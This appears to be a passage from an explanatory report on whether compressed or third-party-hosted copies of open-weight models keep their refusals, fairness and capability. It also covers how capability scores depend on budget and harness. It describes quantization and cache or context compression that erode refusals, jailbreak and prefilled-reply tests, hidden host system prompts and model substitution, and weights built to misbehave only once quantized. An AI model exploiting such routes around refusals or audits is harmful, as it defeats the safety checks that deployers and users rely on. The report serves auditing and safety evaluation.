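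At 4 bits, two of the models shifted, in opposite directions. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-3B continued into harmful content for 24.2 per cent of requests, compared with 18.0 per cent for the original. Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 6 to 33. Llama-3.2-3B showed no such effect, but on 400 jailbreak prompts its 4-bit copy complied 34.8 per cent of the time, compared with 45.0 per cent for the original. The copy also refused 5.7 points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so its lower compliance doesn't mean that it had become better at recognising harm.

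Kaya then built artificial copies to separate the size of the rounding error from its pattern. If *W* is a table of weights and *E* its rounding error, the 4-bit copy is *W* + *E*. One artificial copy used *W* − *E*, which would turn the 0.07 in the earlier example into 0.09 instead of 0.05. Three more copies shuffled the errors among the weights in each group, and another three replaced them with random noise of the same size.

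| Copy | Qwen2.5-3B, reply already begun | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Real 4-bit copy | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| Average of six shuffled or random copies | +0.4 | −1.1 |
| Error reversed | −3.0 | +3.7 |

The figures are changes in compliance, in percentage points. Compliance shifted in opposite directions in the real and reversed copies, though neither shift was significant alone. When Kaya halved or doubled the error, the shift shrank or grew roughly in proportion. The real rounding error therefore affects compliance in a way that noise of the same size does not on average.

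The evidence is stronger for Qwen2.5-3B than for Llama-3.2-3B. The six artificial Llama copies ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 points, and the three shuffled ones averaged −4.8, nearly half the real shift. Kaya chose the main tests in advance but kept the plan in a private repository. The main judge was itself a 4-bit model.

The number of bits is therefore a poor guide to whether compression will change a model's behavior. AWQ reproduced Qwen2.5-3B's shift but not Llama-3.2-3B's, and Q4_K_M shifted neither model, which fits Kadadekar's results for that format. Kaya advises using 8 bits where memory allows and otherwise comparing each compressed copy with its own original.

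### Failures in the cache

Engineers often judge a compressed model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts a reference text. If the model assigns probabilities *p*₁ to *pₙ* to the text's *n* tokens, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log *pᵢ*). *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou, 2026) compared perplexity with refusals in 11 models of 3.8 to 72 billion parameters, keeping the weights at 16 bits and compressing only the KV cache.

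Their main measure is the share of prompts that the original model refused but the compressed copy complies with. It doesn't count changes from compliance to refusal, so a low figure could reflect the harmless reshuffling that Kaya found in 8-bit copies. The high figures are too large for reshuffling to explain.

Changes in perplexity could understate or overstate the loss of refusals. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral-7B's perplexity rose by only 3 per cent, but the model lost 15.2 per cent of its refusals. At 3 bits, LLaMA-3.1-8B's perplexity rose to 31.0, but the model lost only 1.7 per cent of its refusals. Perplexity was a clear warning sign for Qwen-2.5-7B. It had already multiplied by 1,803 at 6 bits, and at 4 bits the model lost 90.3 per cent of its refusals.

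Several models lost few of their refusals until the compression became extreme. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8 per cent of its refusals at 3 bits and 91.8 per cent at 2 bits. LLaMA-3.1-8B also had no large loss until 2 bits, where it lost 58.1 per cent. Size helped somewhat, since Mistral-Small, with 24 billion parameters, was safe at 4 bits and the 7-billion-parameter model was not. But Qwen-2.5-72B still lost 98.4 per cent at 2 bits.

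Ordinary serving settings can also cause the problem. In the vLLM engine, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 30.3 per cent of its refusals with one 8-bit floating-point cache format. It lost 7.1 per cent with another that uses more of its 8 bits for precision and fewer for range. A host can choose either format without changing the weights and need not tell its customers.

Xu and colleagues trace the differences to outliers. Each key or value has many components, called channels. If all the channels share one set of levels, a channel with a very wide range makes the steps between levels large, and the narrow channels lose their detail, as 0.07 and 0.12 did. A model is vulnerable if its refusals depend on narrow channels. To test for this, they compress the most sensitive layer twice, once with shared levels and once with separate levels for each channel, and calculate 1 − (refusals lost with separate levels)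 / (refusals lost with shared levels). A value near 1 means separate levels prevent nearly all of the loss.

The value was 1 for Gemma-2-9B, and giving each group of 64 channels its own levels cut the loss at 2 bits from 91.8 to 2.7 per cent. Qwen-2.5-7B had a value of 0.55 and needed a different remedy. Keeping the cache of its first two layers at 16 bits cut the loss at 4 bits from 90.3 to 1.9 per cent, but used 7 per cent more memory. The researchers say their method led to the right kind of remedy for all nine of their main models. LLaMA-3.1-8B is a doubtful case, because the finer levels they prescribed raised its loss by 46 per cent in one test.

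They also offer a mathematical reason why perplexity can miss these failures. If the directions that control refusal carry a fraction α of the average energy per dimension, their signal-to-noise ratio is α times the overall ratio. For α between 0.001 and 0.01, refusal is 100 to 1,000 times as vulnerable as the representation as a whole. But the researchers chose that range because it would explain their results, so the explanation is still a hypothesis.

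### Compressing the request itself

*Does Context Compression Preserve Refusal Alignment?* (Nguyen and Lin, 2026) tests two types of encoder. ICAE turns any text into a fixed number of vectors, and ARC produces more vectors for longer texts. Developers train both to preserve a text's meaning, but that training doesn't reward preserving whatever makes a model refuse.

| Model | Encoder | Harmful requests refused as plain text | Refused after compression |
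|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | ICAE | 62.8% | 10.9% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 | ARC | 20.5% | 9.0% |
| LLaMA-2-7B-Chat | ICAE | 97.4% | 85.9% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct | ARC | 96.2% | 36.5% |

Refusals also fell for the same four models on two public sets of harmful requests. In one experiment, the researchers adjusted the ICAE vectors before the model received them, and refusals returned to nearly their original level. This suggests that the model could still refuse but no longer received the usual cue to do so.

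Nguyen and Lin compressed the whole request, whereas a typical system would compress a long patient record and leave the nurse's question as plain text. Their experiment shows that compression can weaken a model's refusals even when it preserves the request's meaning, but it does not estimate how much they would weaken if the hospital compressed only its records.

### New stereotyped answers

Quality scores can also miss behaviours other than refusal. In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) asked three models 12,148 questions about people of different ages, religions and other groups. The questions didn't give enough information for an answer, so "unknown" was always correct. Each model answered every question five times at each of five levels of precision.

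The researchers picked out the questions to which the 16-bit model never gave the stereotyped answer, then counted how many got that answer at least once after compression.

| Model | New stereotypes, 4-bit | Rise in perplexity, 4-bit | New stereotypes, 3-bit | Rise in perplexity, 3-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.2% | 4.0% | 6.0% | 27.5% |
| Mistral-7B | 5.6% | 2.8% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
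| Phi-3.5-mini | 3.4% | 10.5% | 21.1% | 83.3% |

Mistral-7B had the smallest rise in perplexity at 4 bits and the most new stereotypes. (The paper's abstract puts the rise at 4 bits under 3 per cent for all three models, but its own table shows this only for Mistral-7B.)

The count includes only changes toward stereotyped answers. Questions that had always received the stereotyped answer received it less often at 3 bits, but the average share of stereotyped answers still rose from 17.5 to 24.2 per cent, and the share of "unknown" answers fell from 76.4 to 63.1 per cent. The models also sampled their answers at random, so a second run of the uncompressed model would have produced a few "new" stereotypes too. The 8-bit copies produced them on 0.1 to 0.9 per cent of questions, which suggests that few were due to chance.

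### What could predict a loss of refusals?

If researchers knew which part of a model produces refusals, they might inspect that part instead of testing every compressed copy. A model's internal state at each layer is a list of thousands of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with that many dimensions. States that lead to a refusal tend to lie further along one direction in this space, called the refusal direction, and most attempts to find the part responsible start from it.

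This direction has not been a reliable predictor. Kadadekar found that it barely turned in any AWQ or GPTQ copy, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Kaya measured how far the states lay along it and found that the real rounding error moved them the expected way in both models. However, several other copies of Qwen2.5-3B, including one with random noise in place of the rounding error, moved almost as far without becoming more compliant. The Llama copy with twice the normal error had the largest change in behaviour, but its states moved the opposite way. In Nguyen and Lin's experiment, compression changed the average position along the direction from positive to negative for both ICAE models, yet LLaMA-2-7B-Chat still refused 85.9 per cent of harmful requests.

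Particular neurons might matter instead. Kadadekar selected the 5 per cent in each layer whose activity differed most between harmful and harmless requests. Rounding errors were 1.39 times as large in these neurons as elsewhere, but this difference did not distinguish the dangerous copies from the others.

Another proposed explanation involves the markers in the chat template. Kaya cites *Quantization Breaks the Format* (2026), in which Park, Kim and Lee wrote the start of a compliant reply into the model's turn. At 2 bits, failures were most common in the smallest models. Kaya's Qwen2.5-3B had a similar weakness, but Llama-3.2-3B changed only when it began the reply itself, so the markers can't be the whole explanation.

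When a model complies with a harmful request, the reply alone doesn't show whether it failed to recognise the danger or recognised it and complied anyway. In *Silent Alarm*, Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) therefore examine the model just before it produces its first token. At each layer, they list the 100 words the model is most disposed to use later and count those related to danger or refusal. Their score is the probability that a harmful request produces a higher count than a harmless one that sounds alarming. They warn that a model can score well and still give a harmful reply, so the method may help diagnose a failure but can't rule one out.

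In Kadadekar's study, the wording of refusals predicted failures better than anything inside the model. Copies that refused less often after compression began their remaining refusals in more varied ways. An index of four features of refusal wording flagged all nine dangerous rows and the near miss, and rated 23 of the 45 compressed rows as low risk. However, Kadadekar set the index's thresholds on the same 45 rows, so it may do worse elsewhere. Using it also requires sending the copy harmful requests, and counting the refusals at that point takes little extra work.

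None of these methods allows for sabotage, and an attacker can design weights that behave well until someone quantizes them.

### What a quality check can replace

A quality check can be enough to reject a compressed model. Kaya's GPTQ version of Qwen2.5-3B and the SmoothQuant version of Gemma-7B predicted text so badly that there was no point in testing their refusals.

Passing the check establishes much less, because perplexity is an average over many tokens and a refusal can depend on very few. Suppose compression reduces the probability of the correct token from 0.9 to 0.1 at ten of a reference text's 10,000 tokens. Perplexity rises by only about 0.2 per cent, but if those ten tokens were the first words of refusals, the copy would usually comply in each case. Most reference texts contain no harmful requests, so the perplexity might not change at all. On Llama-3.2-3B, Kaya's half-sized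 rounding error was equivalent to a 0.5 per cent rise in perplexity, yet it reduced compliance with jailbreak prompts by 5.8 points.

A safety test can't replace the quality check either. The SmoothQuant copy of Gemma-7B would have scored perfectly on a test that counted only unsafe answers.

The hospital's engineers therefore need to send the laboratory's 1,000 requests to both the original and the compressed copy, and compare the replies request by request. Suppose the copy complies with 30 requests that the original refused, and refuses 10 that the original answered. The refusal rate falls from 98 to 96 per cent, with a margin of error of about 1.2 points on the difference, so the true loss could be anywhere from 0.8 to 3.2 points. The safety officer, who allows a loss of two points, would need a larger test to decide. The engineers would also have to repeat the test if they later changed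 the precision of the cache, even though the weights file would stay the same.

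## Is an open-weight model the same model when different companies host it?

Copies of an open-weight model hosted by different companies can behave differently even when they share a name. Anyone may download the weights, so many companies run copies and sell access to them. Each company chooses its own configuration and usually discloses only part of it. Researchers have measured very large differences in speed between copies, and smaller differences in accuracy that can still matter.

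Suppose the hospital rents a hosted copy of the model instead of running it itself. Its agent sends every request to an endpoint, which is one provider's address for a named model, and receives text or tool calls in return. The engineers can no longer see the number format or the cache settings. To judge the hosted copy, the safety officer has only the laboratory's refusal rate and the fact that the hosted model has the same name as the one the laboratory tested.

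### What a host can change

A host chooses the number format of the weights and the cache, applies the chat template, and may add a system prompt that the customer never sees. It can also set a shorter context limit than the model allows, in which case a long patient record may not fit. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) treats this limit as a threshold, because an endpoint that can't hold the input is useless for the task at any price.

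If the customer doesn't specify a temperature, the host's default applies. Tool calls also depend on the host's software. The model writes each call as text in a certain format, and the host has to convert that text into a structured call. If the conversion fails for a search call, the hospital's agent never runs the search.

Hosts can also filter requests and replies. For example, *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) notes that Microsoft's Azure service applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not. Finally, a host can route requests among several servers, or even to a related model.

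### Weights, variants and families

"The same model" can refer to an exact set of weights (a checkpoint), a named variant such as a "thinking" version, or a whole family such as Qwen3. Li and colleagues distinguish these meanings because claims about each need different evidence. An endpoint's name can identify at most the variant, since the host may have fine-tuned or compressed the weights.

Results for one member of a model family may not hold for another. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) measured how models choose between tools that do the same job. A thinking variant of Qwen3-4B differed from four other Qwen3 models in these choices about 14 times as much as those four differed from each other.

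The weights behind a model name can also change over time. According to Abraham and Bucknall, the name "deepseek-chat" stayed the same through ten documented releases in nineteen months. An evaluation that gives only this name doesn't identify which release the evaluators tested.

### How much endpoints differ

Li and colleagues studied hosted open-weight models from October to December 2025, using request logs, price lists and speed measurements from AI Ping, a service that routes customers' requests among hosts. AI Ping listed 29 hosts, 23 of which offered DeepSeek-V3/R1. For popular models, most hosts charged close to the official price, but their speed, context limits and error messages varied much more. The share of responses that were slow by AI Ping's standard ranged from under 0.3 per cent at some hosts to nearly 5 per cent at others.

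Some of these differences could break an agent. In a test of 18 hosts, an average of 12.2 hosts per model supported OpenAI's request format, but only 3.6 supported Anthropic's. Some hosts reported a failed request as successful and returned an empty reply, which an agent could mistake for an answer.

The researchers also estimated what customers gain by choosing among hosts. About 1.5 million requests to Qwen3-32B cost 4,577 yuan through AI Ping's routing, compared with 7,355 yuan at the official price. Routing also made DeepSeek-V3.2 about 90 per cent faster on average than its official endpoint. But the study didn't establish that the replies were equally good. Several of the researchers work for AI Ping's team, which they disclose as a conflict of interest.

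*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) measured the quality of 78 endpoints, 19 of which served OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120B. The table shows how those 19 differed.

| Measure | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Speed (tokens per second) | 248 | 2,988 |
| Price (dollars per million tokens) | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| AIME 2025, competition mathematics (% correct) | 41.5 | 51.0 |
| HumanEval+, programming (% correct) | 80.5 | 86.2 |
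| Combined quality score (out of 100) | 73.8 | 78.6 |
| Usable context (thousands of tokens) | 90 | 130 |
| Fidelity (out of 100) | 91.8 | 100.0 |

Fidelity measures how closely an endpoint's token probabilities match those of a reference endpoint on 1,024 prompts, and a score of 100 means no difference. The reference was a 16-bit endpoint run by the chip company Cerebras.

The paper gives two figures for the AIME gap. Its list of contributions and a table caption put it at 12.5 points, while the main analysis puts it at 9.5. The published scores support 9.5, which is the difference between the highest and lowest scores.

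Number format appears to explain most of this gap. The paper classes 13 of the endpoints as 16-bit and six as FP8 (an 8-bit format) or "Turbo", a name some hosts give to faster versions. On average, the six scored 9.0 points lower on AIME, and their fidelity was 92.1, compared with 99.7 for the 16-bit endpoints. The full range of AIME scores was only 9.5 points, so the endpoints within each class must have had almost identical scores. Such close agreement is surprising on a test of 30 problems, given how much scores on an earlier AIME varied between Yuan and colleagues' configurations.

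There are other reasons to want a replication. The paper's appendix lists 24 endpoints for a group that is supposed to contain 19. It also counts Together AI's standard endpoint as 16-bit, whereas Abraham and Bucknall found that Together lists the same model at MXFP4, a 4-bit format. Together may have changed its set-up between the two studies, but if it didn't, at least one endpoint is misclassified.

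*Token Arena* presents the fidelity score as a way to detect undisclosed quantization. However, the hosts had labelled the six low-scoring endpoints as quantized, so this comparison only shows that the score can detect disclosed quantization. The researchers say they don't penalise hosts that disclose compression in an endpoint's name.

### Comparing an endpoint with a reference

A user can test an endpoint without the host's help. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) describes a test that sends the same prompts to the endpoint and to a trusted reference copy, which can be the developer's published weights running on the user's own machine. Both copies choose tokens at random, so their replies will differ even if the copies are identical. The test checks whether replies from the two copies differ more than replies from a single copy do.

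The test compares two replies to the same prompt by counting the positions where their characters or tokens match. The distance between the reference copy and the endpoint is the average number of matches between pairs of reference replies, plus the average between pairs of endpoint replies, minus twice the average between a reference reply and an endpoint reply.

For example, suppose every reply is one word. The reference answers "yes" 70 per cent of the time and "no" 30 per cent, while the endpoint gives each answer half the time. Two reference replies match with probability 0.7² + 0.3² = 0.58. Two endpoint replies match with probability 0.5, as do a reference reply and an endpoint reply. The distance is therefore 0.58 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.08. The distance would be 0 if both copies had the same probabilities.

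With a limited sample, even identical copies will rarely have a distance of exactly 0. The user therefore pools the replies, splits them at random into two groups, and recalculates the distance, repeating this many times. If the original distance is larger than 95 per cent of the recalculated distances, the user concludes that the copies differ. The user will wrongly reach this conclusion for about 5 per cent of identical copies.

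The test can also miss a real difference. In simulations with 25 prompts and about ten replies to each, the median chance of detecting an altered copy was 77.4 per cent. The alterations included quantization and watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text. The test was much worse at telling 16-bit from 32-bit copies.

In summer 2024, the researchers tested 31 endpoints from nine hosts, covering four of Meta's Llama models. They accepted a match with Meta's weights at either 32-bit or 16-bit precision and lowered the false-alarm rate to 1 per cent. Eleven endpoints failed, when fewer than one would be expected to fail by chance. Each audit cost a dollar or less.

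Perplexity's endpoints failed every test. Its copy of Llama-3 8B differed from Meta's weights about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo, another company's model, did, and its replies were less varied than the reference's. A lower temperature would have this effect, but the researchers had requested a temperature of 1. Together AI's endpoints all passed, even though it was one of only two hosts that had disclosed changes likely to affect replies (in its case, quantization). The paper discloses that Liang co-founded Together AI.

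A failed test doesn't prove that an endpoint's replies are worse. On a programming benchmark, the distance between two copies explained only about 39 per cent of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Two copies that differ can also pass if the sample is too small to reveal the difference. Many of the test's prompts asked for a continuation of a Wikipedia article, so the hospital's safety officer would learn little from them about refusals. The officer could use the laboratory's 1,000 harmful requests instead, but counting the refusals would then be easier than running the test.

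### False alarms and mixed traffic

Later studies found that the test can be too weak or too sensitive. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) found that the test detected 8-bit quantization in a smaller model less than 20 per cent of the time, and usually near 5 per cent, which is no better than the false-alarm rate. It also found large distances between copies of the same model, even at reputable hosts, and attributed them to differences in inference software.

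A hidden system prompt can also make a test classify a model as different when its weights are unchanged. Wang and colleagues tried three system prompts on each of five models: a single space, one sentence and about 50 tokens. Gao and colleagues' test classified the model as different in 10 of the 15 cases, including three where the prompt was only a space.

Wang and colleagues propose comparing tool choices instead. For example, they might offer a model three ways to send an email and record which one it picks. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, their test distinguished all 630 pairs of different models and raised one false alarm in the 15 cases. Of nine commercial endpoints, it rejected two and the older test rejected eight, but nobody outside the hosts knows which results were right.

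The new test is less sensitive to harmless changes, but also to some that matter. It accepted a 4-bit copy of Qwen2.5-7B, even though 4-bit compression can reduce refusals. An alarm about a system prompt is false if the user only wants to know whether the weights are the same. But the safety officer wants to know whether the laboratory's refusal rate still applies, and an added system prompt is a good reason to doubt that.

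Most hosts may add little or nothing to the prompt, though. Hosts report how many input tokens each request used. Wang and colleagues compared these counts with those expected from the official chat templates for 75 endpoints on OpenRouter, which passes requests on to many hosts. The counts differed for 44 per cent of the endpoints, but only nine had a constant surplus, which would indicate a fixed hidden prompt. For five of those nine, the surplus was a single token.

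A dishonest host could also send only some requests to a cheaper model. The tool-choice test failed to detect GPT-5.4-mini standing in for GPT-5.4 once the genuine model handled 40 per cent of requests. *API-TAIL* (2026) addresses this by measuring how surprising each reply would be if the claimed model had written it. A different temperature or system prompt shifts all the scores together, whereas a substitute model produces some replies that remain unusual at any temperature.

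These methods all need a reference that the user trusts. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) compares single-token replies, which reduces the test to a few hundred output tokens, but it still needs a trusted reference. Stronger checks are possible if the host cooperates. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes one such check, TOPLOC, in which the host commits to a compact record of the model's intermediate values. A validator can later use this record to detect a change of model, prompt or precision.

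### Moonshot's checks and the hosts' side

Some developers test hosts themselves. Moonshot AI, which makes the open-weight Kimi models, publishes a program that sends a fixed set of prompts to a host. EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier* explains that the program compares the host's tool calls with those from Moonshot's own service. It checks whether the host's copy calls a tool on the same prompts as Moonshot's and whether the calls have the right format.

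Moonshot AI's *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports November 2025 results for Kimi K2 Thinking. Moonshot's standard endpoint made 1,958 tool calls, its Turbo endpoint made 1,984, and Fireworks, another host, made 1,703. Every call had a valid format. However, Fireworks made 13 per cent fewer calls than Moonshot's standard endpoint, while Moonshot's own endpoints differed by only about 1 per cent.

Moonshot has since added tests of image input, programming and long mathematical answers. The long answers can reveal cache faults that short tests miss. In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot also promises a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models so that they can find problems before customers do. Moonshot also sells access to Kimi, so it competes with the companies it ranks, but anyone can run its program and check the results.

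Hosts aren't responsible for every difference. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's results for Kimi K2 on the vLLM engine. Part of the solution was to update the published model files, which suggests that a host could have followed the original files correctly and still had tool calls fail.

The customer's settings can also lower a score. *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* directs users to recommended settings because benchmark results depend on them. For instance, a customer who sets the output token limit too low may cut off a reasoning model before it reaches an answer and then blame the host. Even with the right settings, a gap of a few points on a short test may be noise.

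### From a published evaluation to a served version

Fuller documentation from providers would reduce customers' need to test for substitutions. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, examines the public documentation of seven developers and six hosts. To connect a safety evaluation to the system in use, a provider would have to document the exact version that the developer evaluated, show in its service which version answers each request, and explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation or limit its earlier safety claims. None of the 13 providers did all three.

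The researchers also ran four small experiments. They examined replies that steer a user toward safety without refusing, compared endpoints for DeepSeek V3, compared languages within one deployment, and repeated the same requests over 30 days with random sampling turned off. Behaviour varied with the type of response, the endpoint, the language and the date. These experiments can't identify the cause. For example, two DeepSeek V3 endpoints might differ because of their weights, number format, system prompt or filters. An outsider also can't determine whether the developer's evaluation covered the version that produced a given reply.

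Abraham and Bucknall reached a similar conclusion about nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the developers published numerical safety results, but it can be unclear which version of a model those results describe. For example, OpenAI's report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-main", while customers call a dated version such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't state which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to solving this by naming a fixed version in its evaluation of Claude Opus 4.7, but customers still can't verify that they receive that version. One person did the scoring, and a co-author then checked the evidence.

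Even a fixed version name may not guarantee stable behaviour. For *the name is not the model*, one researcher sent 100 harmful requests to Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, a closed model, both directly and through OpenRouter. A system prompt told the model to be as helpful as possible, so the results don't describe ordinary use. The model complied with 12 per cent of the requests sent directly and 57 per cent of those sent through OpenRouter. By a stricter measure, the OpenRouter figure then fell from 57 to 19 per cent within twelve days, under the same dated version name. A single test of one model can't show how common this is. The cause is unknown, and if it was a system prompt or a filter, a check on the weights would have missed it.

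Customers' contracts may also restrict such tests. Six of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's study either restrict benchmarking directly or ban competing uses in terms broad enough to discourage it. Together AI's terms also prohibit benchmarking.

Replicate, one of the hosts in the study, identifies each deployment by a content hash, a code calculated from the deployed files, and keeps old versions available. If the laboratory ran its refusal test on Replicate and published the hash, the hospital could call the same deployment and know that it was using the same files. Different chips might still round numbers differently.

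## Can a capability be measured apart from tools, budget and safeguards?

Every capability test involves some choice of tools, budget and safeguards, since "no tools" and "one attempt" are choices too. Suppose a laboratory reports that its model solved 30 per cent of a set of hard dosing problems. With a calculator, the same weights might have solved 60 per cent, and with ten attempts at each problem they might have solved more. No single score is the model's true capability, but an evaluator can still make a definite claim about the weights by stating which configurations count and reporting the best score among them.

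### The best score over a stated set

Let *C* be a set of configurations, each of which specifies, among other things, how much time and money the model may use, and let *s*(*c*) be the model's score in configuration *c*. The model's capability relative to *C* is the highest *s*(*c*) for any *c* in *C*. Adding configurations to *C* can raise this number but never lower it. Evaluators usually try only a few members of *C*, so, ignoring chance variation in scores, the best score they find is a lower bound on this capability.

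A model's success in one configuration counts for every set of configurations that includes it, but a failure does not show whether the model would succeed in an untested one. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, warns that a pass rate alone does not indicate whether someone could engineer a model to solve more tasks.

Evaluators need to choose *C* carefully, because a configuration can contain the answer. Almost any model could solve the dosing problems if the prompt listed the correct doses. The news site The Decoder describes a less obvious case, in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a familiar game with a harness that people had built by hand for that game, but 0 per cent on an unfamiliar game. Much of the skill was evidently in the harness. Evaluators can guard against this by using tasks that the harness's builders have never seen.

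Picking the best of several noisy scores also tends to select one that is high partly by chance. Across Yuan and colleagues' 12 configurations, one reasoning model's scores had a standard deviation of about 9 points. If all 12 were equally good and the scores varied only by chance, the highest would be about 15 points above the average. An evaluator should therefore run the winning configuration again before reporting its score.

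### Attempts and budgets

If a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a problem on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. The user benefits only if they can recognise a correct answer. A mathematician with a program that checks proofs can do this, and so can an attacker trying to get into a network. A nurse with ten different suggested doses and no way to check them may be no better off than with one.

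An average of 10 per cent over many problems doesn't justify the same calculation. The model might always solve 10 problems in a set of 100 and never solve the other 90. Its average would be 10 per cent, but ten attempts at every problem would still solve only those 10. Evaluators have to run each problem several times to find out how much extra attempts help.

Changing the configuration between attempts can also help. *FrontierMath Tier 4*, from the research organisation Epoch AI, describes a test of GPT-5 Pro, an older OpenAI model, on 48 very difficult mathematics problems. The model was run in OpenAI's web app and in Epoch AI's own scaffold. It solved six problems each time, but eight different problems across the two runs, so someone who used both configurations and could check the answers would have solved two more than with either one alone.

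A model can also use a larger budget to work longer on one attempt. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks in software engineering, mathematics, medicine and cybersecurity. They warn that many evaluations use a single restrictive budget, so a low score may reflect the set-up rather than the model. According to The Decoder, UK AISI found that success rates rose by up to 25 per cent with more computing time, and that newer models benefited more than older ones. A fixed limit would then understate the newest models' capabilities most and make progress look slower than it is. UK AISI's *More compute, more capability* confirms that raising the limit changes how fast the best models appear to improve.

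METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, suggests in a note that a raw score is enough if spending beyond a reasonable amount hardly changes it. If extra spending raises the score a lot, the measure has to take the spending into account.

### Open problems at $300 each

Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős benchmark shows how much a score can depend on the budget. It consists of 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied, all unsolved as of August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language for proofs, so that a computer can check the result. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports the first results for five models, each with one attempt per problem and a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two problems, and the other four solved none.

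Epoch AI also tried the same version of Astra with larger budgets and different scaffolds. Across all attempts, Astra solved five of the 68, at a cost of over $220,000, compared with roughly $20,000 for the benchmark run. Epoch AI keeps 3 per cent as the official score because the extra attempts didn't follow a fixed protocol. By the definition above, though, all five solutions count toward what Astra can do with more money.

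Whether one of the extra three counted depended on Astra's prices. Adamczewski and Bloom explain in *FrontierMath Erdős* that OpenAI had not yet published those prices, so their software charged Astra at the rates for an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The real prices were about twice as high. Astra had disproved a third conjecture during the benchmark run, but the true cost was $405, which was too high for the result to count, so they removed it from the score. At the older model's prices it would have counted, and the score would have been three out of 68.

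Astra's success rate varied widely between problems. It solved one conjecture in six of six attempts, another in four of four, a third in two of four, and two more in one of three attempts each. On 56 other conjectures it made 172 attempts and solved none. Overall, 14 of 192 attempts succeeded, or about 7 per cent. If the chance of success had been the same for every problem, the 172 attempts would have produced about 12 solutions. More attempts evidently help with a few problems at the edge of the model's ability and do little for most of the rest, at least at these budgets.

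The scores of zero are weak evidence about mathematical ability, because a model may find an argument and then fail to write it in Lean. When an OpenAI model settled another Erdős problem, its proof was 18 pages in ordinary mathematical language, but the Lean version was 1.2 million lines of code. Most of that code rebuilt a known result that Lean's library lacked.

Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), reports that people or AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October 2026. Many of the solutions came from the more than 700 proofs that OpenAI released that month. Epoch AI lists outside solutions separately from its own results.

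### GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3

Money isn't always what limits a score. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, in which a player has to work out both the rules and the goal. Its maker, the ARC Prize Foundation, scores how efficiently a model uses its moves compared with people. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026, gives results for the same model in two harnesses, and the harness with the higher scores was also much cheaper to run. (ARC Prize uses "harness" to include what the model can remember between moves, which elsewhere would be part of the scaffold.)

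| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard (%) | Score, Provider Adapter (%) | Cost, Standard (thousands of dollars) | Cost, Provider Adapter (thousands of dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2 | 96.7 | 49.8 | 23.5 |
| Low | 17.5 | 98.0 | 38.2 | 21.3 |
| Medium | 38.6 | 98.4 | 48.1 | 19.3 |
| High | 54.8 | 99.9 | 40.7 | 18.8 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | 98.4 | 37.3 | 18.1 |
| Max | 62.7 | 98.6 | 26.1 | 17.3 |

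The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface. The model can write notes to carry forward, but it doesn't get its earlier hidden reasoning back. The Provider Adapter uses memory features designed by the model's developer. For Astra, the adapter returns the hidden reasoning from earlier moves with each new request and replaces a long conversation history with a summary, a process called compaction.

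OpenAI had already complained about the Standard harness in July. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. The model could still see brief notes and recent moves, but it had to work out the game again each time. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent, with a sixth of the output. This probably explains why Astra's better scores also cost less.

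OpenAI argues that it uses these settings in training and in its own products, so a test without them measures an artificial handicap. ARC Prize replies that a generally intelligent system should be able to solve the games through the minimal interface, and that only a shared interface allows a fair comparison between companies. The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* distinguishes the assembled system that scored 99.9 per cent from the model that is on sale, but concedes that any developer can use the same features.

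The higher score is good evidence about Astra's weights. The adapter returns the model's own earlier reasoning and contains no strategy for any game, unlike the hand-built harness that helped Opus 4.6. ARC Prize also ran the test on unpublished games. If retained reasoning is in *C*, Astra's capability relative to *C* is close to 100 per cent.

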